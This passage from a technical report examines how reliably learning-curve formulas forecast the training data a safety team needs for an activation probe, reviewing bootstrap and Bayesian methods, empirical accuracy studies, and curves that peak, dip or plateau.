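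More precise measurements between the existing anchors can separate the curves, but they require many more test cases. With 400 test cases, a measured error near 0.105 has a standard error of about 0.015, more than three times the gap between the curves at the midpoint. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 20,000 test cases.

Widening the range of training sizes works better. At 40,000 examples, the error is 0.065 with the floor and 0.056 without it, although by then the team has bought much of the data it was trying to budget for. Small anchors need less data, and at 100 examples the two formulas give errors of 0.35 and 0.26, a gap that even a few hundred test cases would reveal. But a curve with a floor might also start slowly, which would keep its error at 100 examples below 0.35 and make it look like the curve without a floor. Weighting schemes that discount small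 anchors also discard some of the evidence about the floor.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses fits of a formula that adds several power-law terms. When the anchors span a narrow range, the fit's condition number, which measures how much noise can be magnified in the constants, grows with the inverse square of that range on a log scale. Anchors that span a factor of 10 instead of 100 would make the condition number about four times as large. The paper recommends a wider range or a formula with fewer constants.

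Checking the test labels can also help narrow down the fits. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured error of about 3%, so the team can rule out fits with a much lower floor.

### Putting an interval on the answer

The bootstrap estimates how much the forecast requirement depends on which subsets the team drew. If the team trained eight probes at each anchor, it picks eight of each anchor's results at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It then refits the formula and solves again for the data needed to reach the target. After 1,000 rounds it has 1,000 requirements, and the middle 900 form a 90% interval. If the fitted floor is above the target in some rounds, the team should count those requirements as infinite, because dropping them would make the forecast look safer than it is.

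This procedure misses some of the noise, because the largest anchor has only one possible subset and all the probes are scored on the same test set. If the test cases happen to be easy and every measured error is 0.005 too low, then on the example curve with a floor, the team would forecast 14,400 examples instead of 22,500 for a target of 0.07, and every bootstrap round would repeat the mistake. Resampling the test cases as well includes this error in the interval. Bootstrap intervals can also be implausibly narrow if the optimiser stops too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a reanalysis that found this problem in a prominent 2022 study of language-model scaling.

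The most serious omission is uncertainty about the formula, because every round uses the same one. If the true curve has a floor and the team fits a pure power law, extra repeats only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Hoiem and colleagues calculate 95% bounds directly from the variances at each anchor, without resampling, but they treat the formula and the exponent as fixed, so their bounds leave out the trade-off between exponent and floor.

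Mlodozeniec and Frei account for that trade-off by searching for every fit that is nearly as good as the best one. Their algorithm divides the possible floors, heights and exponents into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting loss in each box. It discards boxes that cannot come close to the best fit, splits the others and repeats. The surviving fits give the highest and lowest predictions at any size. For a formula with three constants, finding each of these predictions took under a minute. The range has no probability attached, because the team decides what counts as "nearly as good". It also ignores noise in the measured errors and relies on a single formula.

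A team can guard against choosing a wrong formula by fitting several. Lucas and colleagues fitted eight to the same measurements and treated the smallest and largest estimated requirements as the best and worst cases. In image classification, this range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But the range can be too wide to help a buyer, as on one object-detection dataset, where it ran from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement. It can also miss the true requirement, because the usual formulas all assume that gains steadily shrink and can all be wrong if the curve has a break beyond the last anchor.

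Bayesian extrapolation assigns probabilities to whole curves. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each curve is before any measurement, then raises the probability of curves that pass close to the measured points. The standard calculation samples large numbers of curves, which is slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network to do the calculation in one step.

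One neural network was trained to forecast learning curves using 10 million artificial examples, made by mixing three formulas and adding noise. The formulas were a power law with a floor, a Janoschek curve (an exponential that can be stretched or sharpened) and a curve based on the inverse of a logarithm. The later part of each curve was hidden, and the network learned to predict it as a probability distribution. It forecasts the rest of a new partial curve in under 0.1 seconds, compared with more than 100 seconds for the best sampling method, and its forecasts are of similar or better quality. A team could use such a network to find the smallest dataset with, say, a 90% chance of reaching the target.

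Adriaensen and colleagues built their network for training curves over epochs, so a team would need a version trained on curves over dataset size. The forecasts of any such network also depend on its prior. On one benchmark, a rule that used the network to stop unpromising training runs early did not work, probably because the real curves had an inflection unlike anything in the prior.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* uses a wider prior, which includes curves with up to three breaks and curves that rise before falling again. However, if a training curve is falling where its hidden part begins, the hidden part never contains a new break, because the researchers judged such breaks too hard to predict. The network's intervals therefore don't account for the possibility that a curve falling at the last anchor will break later.

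Other methods take their prior from real curves. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a method that learns the typical shape and spread of past curves. Its forecasts were more accurate and its uncertainty better calibrated than those of power laws or Adriaensen and colleagues' network, especially when only a small part of the curve was visible, though these were again curves over epochs. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) worked partly with curves over dataset size. They predicted how translation quality would improve from related curves, such as those for translations from the same source language, and needed no more than 30 curves. A safety team with complete curves from earlier probes could try the same approach, but the forecast interval would be too narrow if the new probe behaved unlike the old ones.

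Goedhart and colleagues' confidence bounds apply to the model a team can train with the data it already has. They studied datasets of 75 to 200 cases, which are too small for a separate test set. Their method trains models on many random subsets, tests each model on the remaining cases, calculates a 95% lower bound on its AUROC and takes the median of these bounds. Smaller subsets produce worse models but leave more cases for testing, so the method uses the fitted learning curve to choose a subset size that balances the two.

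As long as more data helps on average, the bound also holds for the model trained on all the cases. In simulations, it held 97% to nearly 100% of the time. The choice of formula matters little here because it affects only the subset size. A team can use the bound to show that it has already reached its target, but not to work out how many more examples would be enough.

A team can test its formula over a short extrapolation by holding out the largest anchor and predicting its error from the others. Suppose the true curve has the 0.05 floor, but the team fits a pure power law to the errors at 1,000 and 3,162 examples. The fit predicts an error of 0.074 at 10,000 examples, where the true error is 0.080. With 400 test cases, the difference is less than half the standard error, so the team would probably accept the wrong formula. The team might detect the mistake with a much larger test set.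 Even then, a good prediction at an extrapolation factor of three is weak evidence that the formula will predict well at a factor of nine, which the target of 0.06 requires.

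## How accurate have data forecasts been?

Researchers test forecasts by holding back most of a large dataset. They fit a formula to the scores of models trained on the rest, extend the curve, and compare it with the scores that models reach when trained on more of the data. Most studies report only the error in predicted performance. A team with a budget also needs to know the error in the predicted amount of data, which is usually much larger because learning curves are flat near most targets. Two studies of image models measured both errors.

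### Seven vision tasks

Lucas and colleagues tested forecasts on seven image tasks, with training sets of 7,000 to 1.3 million images. Three tasks were classification (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet), two were object detection (VOC and nuScenes), and two were segmentation, in which a model marks the parts of a street scene, such as road and cars (BDD100K and a second nuScenes task). They fitted four formulas to the scores: a power law, a logarithm, an arctan curve and an "algebraic root", which rises in a straight line and then levels off. The main forecasts started from 10% of each dataset, or 20% for VOC, so the extrapolation factor reached 10.

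On ImageNet, the typical (root-mean-square) errors in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Formula | Fitted to 10% of the data | Fitted to 20% | Fitted to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Logarithm | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Arctan | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Arctan did badly at forecasting data, though it looks like the obvious choice. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet takes about 900,000 images, but an arctan curve fitted to 125,000 images predicted about 4.5 million. That is five times the true number and more than three times the size of ImageNet's training set. The curve levels off too early, so a small underestimate of accuracy leads to a large overestimate of the data needed. On the nuScenes segmentation task, arctan's estimate was sometimes more than 10 times the amount necessary.

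Starting with much more data did not remove the problem. The forecasts mentioned earlier, which missed the requirement by up to 310,000 images, were fitted to 600,000, an extrapolation factor of only 1.5 for the same target. The worst would have left a team with 34% less data than it needed.

Lucas and colleagues also simulated the process of buying data. A simulated team fits a formula, buys the number of images it recommends, and reads its new score off the true curve. If the score is below the target, the team adds the new point to its partial curve, refits and buys again, for at most one, three or five rounds. The result is a data ratio, the total data collected divided by the amount truly required. A ratio below 1 means the team missed its target.

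The next table shows the lowest data ratio the power law gave across all the targets tried. The last two columns include a correction for the power law's tendency to underestimate the data needed.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| VOC detection | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
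| nuScenes detection | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.09 |
| BDD100K segmentation | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes segmentation | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

When all the data was collected in a single round, the power law forecast only about half the data needed for the hardest target on every task except VOC. The logarithm and the algebraic root also forecast too little. Extra rounds helped a great deal, because each one adds a measurement closer to the target, but collecting 94% of the data needed still misses the target. On ImageNet, all three formulas fell short after five rounds for any target above 62% accuracy.

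A team can correct for an optimistic formula by aiming a fixed number of points above its real target, which raises the formula's estimate of the data needed. Lucas and colleagues set this margin on CIFAR10, choosing the smallest one that would have met every target there, and reused it on the other six tasks. With the margin, the power law, logarithm and algebraic root met every target over five rounds, using between 1.03 and 2.5 times the necessary data.

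In a single round, the same correction could lead to collecting far more data than needed. On nuScenes segmentation, the lowest data ratio at any target was 25 for the power law, 27 for the logarithm and 51 for the algebraic root. On nuScenes detection, the logarithm's lowest ratio was 32. This is probably because raising the target by a few points requires much more data where the curve is nearly flat. A margin tuned on one task is therefore safe to use on another only if the team can collect data in stages.

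A team with only one round left can use the spread between formulas to bound its requirement, but the bounds can stay wide even with plenty of data. When the formulas were fitted to 10% of the data, the range on nuScenes detection reached 31 times the true requirement and contained the true value 88% of the time. Those fits used only two measured points, too few to determine even a formula with three constants. With 50% of the data, the range still reached 27 times the requirement and contained the true value 83% of the time.

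These simulations were somewhat easier than real data purchases. Scores came from a fixed curve drawn through earlier measurements, so no new batch of images was unusually unhelpful. The simulated team also kept the same model and data source throughout, whereas real teams often change both between rounds.

### Starting from a few images per class

Jain and colleagues forecast from much earlier on the learning curve and found mostly the opposite bias. For most classification tasks, they fine-tuned their pretrained models on one to five images per class, fitted each formula to the results, and forecast how much data they would need to match the score from training on 90% of the full dataset. On CIFAR100, this meant extrapolating from 500 images to 45,000, a factor of 90.

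The errors in predicted performance were moderate. Across 16 classification datasets, the plain power law was off by an average of 9.2 percentage points and the piecewise power law by 5.8. Across 10 detection datasets, the averages were 3.6 and 2.4. Both formulas were more accurate over shorter extrapolations. When Jain and colleagues fitted them to 30% of each classification dataset, the average errors fell to 3.2 and 1.6 points, and with 50%, to 1.4 and 0.8.

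The errors in predicted data were much larger. In a single round, the plain power law predicted more than 1,000 times the data needed on three of the 16 classification datasets, and between 9 and 40 times the data needed on three more. But on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, it predicted only a fifth of what the model needed.

Extra rounds can't fix an overshoot, because the team discovers it only after paying for the data. The piecewise formula didn't reliably prevent overshoots either. On four classification datasets, its one-round forecasts were 14 to 90 times too high.

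Limiting how much data was bought at once made a larger difference. Jain and colleagues capped each purchase at the dataset size where three standard deviations of the predicted score reached 5 percentage points. They then trained on the new data, refitted the formula and repeated the process, for up to five rounds. With this limit, average data ratios ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 on the classification datasets and from 0.9 to 3.7 on the detection datasets. In the earlier example where the plain power law overshot 12-fold, the piecewise formula with the limit took two rounds and overshot by a factor of 1.2.

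Jain and colleagues report that the method reduced the error in data estimates by an average of 76% on classification and 91% on detection. Those averages exclude the datasets on which the plain power law overshot by more than 10-fold, so they understate how much the method helps in the worst cases.

Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how the researchers trained their models and fitted their curves. Jain and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments of Lucas and colleagues, training from scratch and fitting to 10% of the data. Their power law missed by 0.9 points on CIFAR10 and 4.0 on CIFAR100, compared with the 39 and 34 points that Lucas and colleagues reported. Arctan, the best formula in the original CIFAR100 experiment, now did worse than the power law, missing by 19.4 points. Jain and colleagues caution that the subsets and training recipes differed between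 the studies.

Lucas and colleagues' version of the power law may be part of the explanation. They fitted it to the score instead of the error and set no upper limit, so it could forecast scores above 100%. With a larger network on CIFAR100, its typical forecast error averaged 276 points on a 100-point scale. A fitting program that kept the floor between 0 and 1 and made the model's error fall towards it could not forecast a score above 100%. A published ranking of formulas is therefore weak evidence about how they will perform in another team's code.

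In an experiment that resembles training an activation probe, Jain and colleagues froze the image network and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Average errors in predicted accuracy were 6.2 points for the plain power law and 4.2 for the piecewise one, somewhat lower than with fine-tuning. They did not report the error in the predicted amount of data for this case.

### Text classification

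Studies of text classifiers report much smaller errors, but they measure only predicted performance.

In *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers to recognise patients' smoking status from two datasets of sentences in hospital discharge summaries, and used a third dataset of artificial waveforms. On each dataset they compared random sampling with three methods that choose which examples to label next, which gave 12 learning curves. They fitted a power law with a floor to the first part of each curve, starting at 80 labels, and refitted it after every 16 additional labels, for 568 fits in all.

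The typical error in predicted accuracy fell below one percentage point after 80 to 560 labels, depending on the curve, but some forecasts were much worse. On one of the smoking datasets with random sampling, the error averaged 1.15 points across all fits but reached 11.4 points in the worst one. Giving more weight to the larger training sets had reduced that average from 2.01 points.

A team with 80 labels will probably do worse than this. Figueroa and colleagues averaged every point over 100 runs, drawing from thousands of labelled sentences, so their partial curves were much smoother than any a team could measure with 80 labels. Earlier work that they review also suggests that forecasts are more accurate with more data. Forecasts for genetic datasets of 53 to 280 samples missed the error rate by 1 to 7 percentage points, while forecasts for datasets of about 1,000 cases generally missed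 by less than one.

Johnson and colleagues tested longer extrapolations on larger collections of documents. They chose their method on four collections and evaluated it on four others, which had 450,000 to 3.6 million training documents each. They measured relative error, so a forecast of 11% when the true error rate is 10% has a relative error of 10%. Using a power law with a floor and retuning the classifier at every size, they had a typical relative error of 9.9% when extrapolating from a tenth of the data and 2.0% from half. Tuning only once raised these figures to 15.1% and 3.2%. Extrapolating from a tenth of the data gave a relative error of 2.1% on Amazon reviews but 19% on Sogou news articles.

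Johnson and colleagues did not convert these errors into amounts of data, but we can do so roughly by assuming that the true curve is a power law with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor. A forecast error rate that is 10% too high then inflates the data requirement by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.3), or about 1.37. At 2% too high, the factor is 1.07, and at 19% it is 1.79. With a floor, the same relative errors would inflate the requirement more.

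They also found that a pure power law could badly underestimate the final error rate, especially when they had tuned the settings only once. A team that used such a forecast would buy too little data.

Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the exercise with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They trained it from scratch on two collections of film reviews, a news dataset and a set of encyclopedia entries. They then fitted three formulas to results from 1% to 10% of the data and combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble's predicted accuracy was off by about 0.9 points on average at 55% to 100% of the data, which is 5.5 to 10 times the most data used for fitting.

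A stopping rule based on the curves was less accurate. Chang and colleagues estimated the number of examples beyond which further gains would be negligible, then compared the estimated accuracy at that size with the accuracy from all the data. On one set of film reviews, the rule chose about 9,000 of the 47,000 examples, and the estimate was 5.6 points away from the full-data accuracy. On the other three datasets, the gap was 2.4 to 2.6 points. A team that stopped labelling at that point could lose more accuracy than the average forecast error of 0.9 points suggests.

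### Clinical prediction

Medical researchers often have pilot studies as small as a safety team's. In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) took pilots of 50 to 450 patients from a study of 1,640 people with breast cancer. They used these to forecast how well a model trained on more patients would predict survival.

Forecasts from the smallest pilots alone were unstable, but they became more stable when Dayimu and colleagues took part of the curve from another breast-cancer study with 1,978 patients. In the simpler version of their method, they take the height and exponent of the power law from the larger study and use the pilot to estimate only the floor. This removes most of the trade-off between floor and exponent, but it assumes that the two curves have the same shape. If the new problem is slower to learn than the old one, the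 forecast will be too optimistic, however carefully the team measures its pilot.

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* introduces pmsims, a software package that simulates patients instead of extrapolating from a pilot. The user describes the expected data, how well the model should perform with unlimited data, and how far below that level it may fall. The program then trains models on simulated datasets of different sizes and, by default, searches for the smallest size at which 80% of the models meet that minimum. This assurance criterion is stricter than requiring the average model to meet the minimum, and it suits a team that will train its final model only once.

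The paper compared pmsims with other methods on three medical prediction problems. For logistic regression, the recommended numbers of patients ranged from 200 to 6,000 on the first problem and from 1,000 to 15,000 on the other two. More complex machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many on average. Part of this spread arises because the methods aim at different measures of performance. But two programs that aimed at the same measure, with the same kind of assurance, could still disagree:

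| Problem | pmsims | samplesizedev |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,510 | 940 |
| Second | 4,198 | 5,047 |
| Third | 1,439 | 1,857 |

The comparison shows that a precise-looking number can depend heavily on the choice of software. It can't show which program is more accurate, because nobody knows the true requirement for these problems. Simulation also can't find the unknown floor, because the user has to supply the best achievable performance at the start.

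### Formulas, borrowed curves and the last measured score

A forecast is worth making only if it beats simpler alternatives. In *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*, Kielhöfer (2024) compared three methods on the database of learning curves that Mohr and colleagues collected. One method fits the Hill formula. Another finds the four most similar curves of the same algorithm on other datasets, rescales them to match the measured points, and averages them at the target size. The third, the baseline, predicts that accuracy will stay at its last measured value.

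Borrowed curves did best when the team had measured very little. From the accuracy at 16 examples alone, they predicted the accuracy at 4,096 examples, 256 times as many, to within about 10 points on average. They kept their advantage until the largest measured size was roughly a tenth to a fifth of the target size. Beyond that, the Hill formula was slightly better at predicting the exact accuracy.

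The formula's advantage over the baseline was modest. When the measured part of the curve was short, the formula improved predictions of the exact accuracy by about 0 to 4 points. *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, a poster by Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn on the same question, concludes that the formula generally doesn't outperform the baseline.

In Kielhöfer's tests, picking the algorithm with the higher current accuracy worked better than picking the one the formula forecast to be more accurate, no matter how much of the curves had been measured. A team comparing two probe designs could therefore do worse by extrapolating both curves than by comparing the designs' latest scores. The team would still need a formula or borrowed curves to forecast how much data to collect.

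### Language-model benchmarks

Recent studies of language models have cast doubt on extrapolation more generally. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined whether a model's scores on practical tests can be predicted from its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text. They reanalysed 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, both rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

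In the plots behind the 39% figure, each point is a different language model, and the horizontal axis shows its loss. A probe's learning curve keeps the language model fixed and changes only the number of labels, so the 39% figure doesn't estimate how often a data forecast for a probe will succeed. There is much less reason to expect a sudden new ability in a linear classifier than in a larger language model.

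Two of the findings matter for training-set size. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's model scores followed a clean trend while another's rose and fell, though the groups shared some training data. They had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices. A team that changes its test set or scoring method should therefore measure the curve again before relying on an old forecast. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results didn't reveal the trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Closely spaced training-set sizes can hide the slope of a learning curve in the same way.

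Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the difficulty of forecasting from small models to poor tuning. They fitted a formula to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no regular pattern. With 64 combinations the pattern was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 the forecast was accurate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the squared forecast error by 98%.

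This study changed the size of the model along with the data, and its recommendations are for research that improves the model on fixed data. Still, its result agrees with what Johnson and colleagues found when they varied only the number of documents. Searching hundreds of settings takes a lot of compute for a language model but little for a linear probe. Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors still compound in extrapolation after thorough tuning.

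### Errors in performance and errors in data

The table separates the two kinds of error. A data ratio above 1 means that the team bought more than it needed.

| Study and method | Extrapolation factor | Typical error | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted performance** | | | |
| Lucas and colleagues, ImageNet, four formulas | Up to 10 | 3 to 60 points | Arctan too pessimistic, the others mostly too optimistic |
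| Jain and colleagues, classification | 90 on CIFAR100 | 9.2 points (power law), 5.8 (piecewise) | Varies by dataset |
| Figueroa and colleagues, power law with floor | Varies, starting from 80 labels | Under 1 point after 80 to 560 labels | Not reported |
| Johnson and colleagues, power law with floor | 10 and 2 | 9.9% and 2.0% of the error rate | Pure power law too optimistic |
| Chang and colleagues, ensemble | 5.5 to 10 | 0.9 points | Not reported |
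| Kielhöfer, borrowed curves | 256 | About 10 points | Not reported |
| **Predicted data** | | | |
| Lucas and colleagues, power law, one round | Up to 10 | Lowest data ratio 0.43 to 0.58 on five of six tasks | Too little data |
| Lucas and colleagues, corrected, five rounds | Up to 10 in total | Data ratio 1.03 to 2.5 | Too much data |
| Jain and colleagues, power law, one round | 90 on CIFAR100 | Data ratio from 0.2 to over 1,000 | Usually too much data |
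| Jain and colleagues, piecewise with limited purchases, up to five rounds | 90 on CIFAR100 in total | Data ratio 0.8 to 3.7 | Mixed |

Forecasts of performance are often accurate enough to be useful, especially when the team already has at least a tenth of the data it will need. Forecasts of how much data will be needed are much less accurate. A single forecast that extrapolates to 10 or more times the current amount of data can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and is sometimes wrong by far more. The methods that stayed within a factor of about four all collected data in several rounds.

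Whether a forecast is too high or too low seems to depend partly on where the partial curve begins. With a handful of examples per class, the error is still falling slowly, and a power law that extends this shallow slope overestimates the data needed. Further along, the same formula tends to miss the coming slowdown and underestimate the data needed. Forecasts made from 50 labels and from 5,000 may therefore need opposite corrections.

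Both studies of predicted data requirements chose targets that the models were known to reach with the full dataset, which is a limitation for safety work. They measured how accurately the formulas forecast a requirement that exists, but not how often the formulas would wrongly predict that a target below the floor could be reached. Both also used images, and none of the text studies in the table compared a predicted data requirement with the true one.

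## When does more data fail to help, or help suddenly?

More data raises the error on some real learning curves, although the formulas that teams fit to these curves assume it never does. A curve peaks if the error falls, climbs to a maximum and then falls again, a pattern also known as sample-wise double descent. A curve dips if the error falls, then rises and never recovers. On other curves, the error never rises but falls unevenly. It may plateau before falling further, and some plateaus end in a sudden drop, which researchers call a phase transition.

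### Why a linear classifier can peak

Suppose a probe reads only two features and has one training example, with features (1, 1) and the label 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, and the usual least-squares method picks the smallest pair, 0.5 and 0.5. The team then adds a second example with almost the same features, (1, 1.01), but the label −1, perhaps because of a labelling mistake. Only one pair of weights, 201 and −200, fits both examples exactly. On a new case with features (1, 0.5), the probe's score jumps from 0.75 to 101. With many more examples, an exact fit would usually be impossible, and the least-squares weights would be much smaller.

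The same thing happens with thousands of features. With far fewer examples than features, many exact fits exist, and the smallest one has fairly modest weights. With far more examples than features, the noise in the labels averages out. When the two numbers are about equal, there is a single exact fit, which reproduces every labelling error and often needs enormous weights to do so.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, analyse this for linear regression. The label is a weighted sum of d independent Gaussian features plus noise with variance σ², and B is the sum of the squared true weights. They use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared fitted weights. The expected squared error on new cases is

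E[ Σᵢ (Bλ²/d + σ²γᵢ²) / (γᵢ² + λ)² ] + σ²

The singular value γᵢ measures how much the training examples vary along the i-th of d perpendicular directions. Without a penalty, each direction that the examples cover adds σ²/γᵢ² to the variance of the fitted weights, so a singular value of 0.1 adds 100 times the noise variance σ². Such small values are most likely when the number of examples is close to d, because the examples then barely cover every direction.

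With a large enough penalty, more data never hurts. As γᵢ shrinks towards zero, the noise term now shrinks too, and the direction contributes at most about B/d, the error from ignoring it. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/B, whatever the number of examples. With that penalty, each direction contributes σ²/(γᵢ² + λ). Adding an example can never reduce a singular value, so no contribution can grow. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that more data never hurts with any larger penalty either, so a team that is unsure of the best value should choose a larger one if it wants to avoid a peak.

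The next table applies the formula to 3,584 features, the number Wu and Wei's probe reads. It uses the noise level from Nakkiran and colleagues' 500-feature example (B = 1, σ² = 0.25). A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.25, and one with the true weights has an error of 0.25.

| Training examples | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
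| 800 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 1,600 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 3,200 | 2.45 | 0.68 |
| 6,400 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 12,800 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

A team training with no penalty on up to 1,600 examples would see its error fall smoothly. Doubling the data to 3,200 would more than double the error. The expected error is infinite at exactly 3,584 examples, and the team would need about 4,800 to bring it back down to its level at 1,600.

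The proof requires features that are independent and equally variable, which activations are not. When Nakkiran and colleagues gave half of 30 features ten times the variance of the others, regression without a penalty peaked twice, near 15 examples and at 30. A tuned penalty removed both peaks, although the best penalty now depended on the number of examples. Tuning also removed the peak for a classifier that used 500 random features of clothing images. They conjecture that tuning always works for Gaussian features, but they found an artificial exception with very uneven noise, where going from one example to two raised the error slightly even with tuning, from 8.16 to 8.18.

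### Which probes are at risk near 3,584 labels

Least squares without a penalty is the riskiest choice. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) carries a similar risk because it estimates how the features vary together and inverts the resulting matrix, which magnifies errors in the directions with the least variation.

Ridge regression is safe only if the penalty is strong enough for the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies each γᵢ² by 100, which makes the same λ 100 times weaker relative to γᵢ². A default penalty that works at one layer may therefore be too weak at a layer with larger activations.

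Logistic regression with a tuned penalty should be fairly safe. Without a penalty, its weights grow without limit as long as some linear rule separates the training examples perfectly. It is then unstable around the point where perfect separation stops being possible, which comes after 3,584 examples. With purely random labels, that point would come at about twice the number of features, or roughly 7,200 examples. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) reviews several studies suggesting that support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the widest gap between the classes, may avoid peaks altogether, but it also cites a result in which a loss of the kind SVMs use produced a peak as the number of features varied.

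A probe that simply compares the average activations of the two classes inverts no matrix, so this mechanism does not affect it.

The location of the peak depends on how many features the probe takes as input. If a team first compresses its activations to 200 numbers, the peak is near 200 labels. Only the labels used in each training run count. For example, five-fold cross-validation on 4,480 labels trains each probe on exactly 3,584.

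### Dipping

More data eventually removes a peak in the error, but not a dip in performance. Loog and Viering give two conditions for a dip: the learner cannot represent any fully correct rule, and it minimises something other than the error on which it is judged.

A probe that assigns each case to the class with the nearer average can meet both conditions. Suppose it reads one feature, and harmful and harmless requests are equally common. All harmful requests have the value 1, while 98% of harmless requests have the value −1 and the other 2% have the extreme value 200. A threshold at 0 would misclassify only the extreme cases, for an error of 1%, and the probe learns this threshold whenever its training set contains no extreme cases. But with unlimited data, the extreme cases pull the harmless average up to 3.02, above the harmful average, so the probe labels nearly every harmless request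 as harmful.

| Training examples per class | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 43% |
| Unlimited | 49% |

Real probes often meet the two conditions in milder forms. A team may train a probe to minimise cross-entropy but judge it by AUROC, or train it on synthetic conversations but test it on real ones. Loog and Viering count negative transfer, in which more data from one source worsens performance on another, as a form of dipping. Curves for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples to label, also often dip, with performance peaking before the algorithm has used all the data.

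Loog and Viering describe some problems in which a learner's expected loss rises for a while as training data is added, even though the learner minimises exactly the loss on which it is judged. These rises can occur at any training-set size, so they are unrelated to the number of features.

A good starting point can have the same effect. Suppose a learner starts with the correct estimate that a coin is fair. After one toss, a standard Bayesian update gives the side that came up a probability of 2/3, and the expected log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. It returns to 0.69 only after many more tosses. Similarly, retraining a good probe on a handful of new examples may make it worse at first.

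### Plateaus and sudden drops

Viering and Loog built a simple classification problem in which error drops suddenly. Each example has 100 features. The first 99 are random noise, and the last is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. The last feature identifies the class perfectly, but using it alone requires a weight of 100. With fewer than 100 examples, least squares can fit the labels with much smaller weights on the noise features, so the classifier does little better than guessing. At 100 examples, the only exact fit is the correct one, and the error drops to zero.

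A ridge penalty, which protects against peaks, makes this plateau longer. With λ = 1, the classifier would still misclassify about four in ten new cases after 1,000 examples, and would need several thousand to get nearly all of them right. Standardising the features first solves the problem, because the informative feature then varies as much as the others. A probe could plateau in the same way if the language model represents a concept along a direction in which its activations vary very little.

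Other plateaus come from the learner. In theoretical studies that Viering and Loog review, simple networks whose weights can take only two values memorise their training examples but do no better than chance on new ones. Once the training examples outnumber the weights, performance jumps. Real transitions are probably more gradual, since the theory assumes infinitely large networks and datasets.

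### How common are ill-behaved curves?

The best evidence comes from LCDB 1.1, a database of learning curves for 28 algorithms on 265 tabular datasets. Yan and colleagues trained each algorithm on 25 different splits of the data at each training-set size, starting at 16 examples. They repeated the experiment with two ways of scaling the features. All of this took about 600,000 hours of processor time.

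One test checks whether a curve ever gets worse. It finds the pair of anchors with the largest rise in average error, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the rise is consistent across the 25 splits. Searching many pairs makes a large accidental rise likely, so the test divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A curve from 16 to 1,600 examples has 54 anchors and 1,431 pairs, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below about 0.000035. A second test looks for gains that do not steadily diminish. It finds the anchor whose error is furthest above a straight line between an earlier and a later anchor, and applies a similar correction.

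Without feature scaling, about 14% of the curves failed at least one test. Peaking appeared in 4.7% of curves and dipping in 7.8%. Standardising the features reduced the share of ill-behaved curves only to 11.8%. The rates varied greatly between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Ill-behaved, unscaled features | Features scaled to a fixed range | Standardised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
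| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Linear SVM | 5.7% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Nearest class average | 7.9% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 26.8% | 16.6% |
| LDA | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| SVM with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% |

The rates of peaking for logistic regression and the linear SVM are both about what the tests could flag by chance. LDA peaked where the number of examples was close to the number of features, as the theory predicts. Rescaling made no difference because it cancels out of LDA's formula. The true rate of peaking may be higher, because about 15% of the datasets in a curated subset have fewer than 16 features, which puts the expected peak before the first anchor.

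The ridge classifier improved greatly with features scaled to a fixed range but not with standardised ones. One likely reason is that scaling to a fixed range usually produces smaller values, which makes the default penalty relatively stronger.

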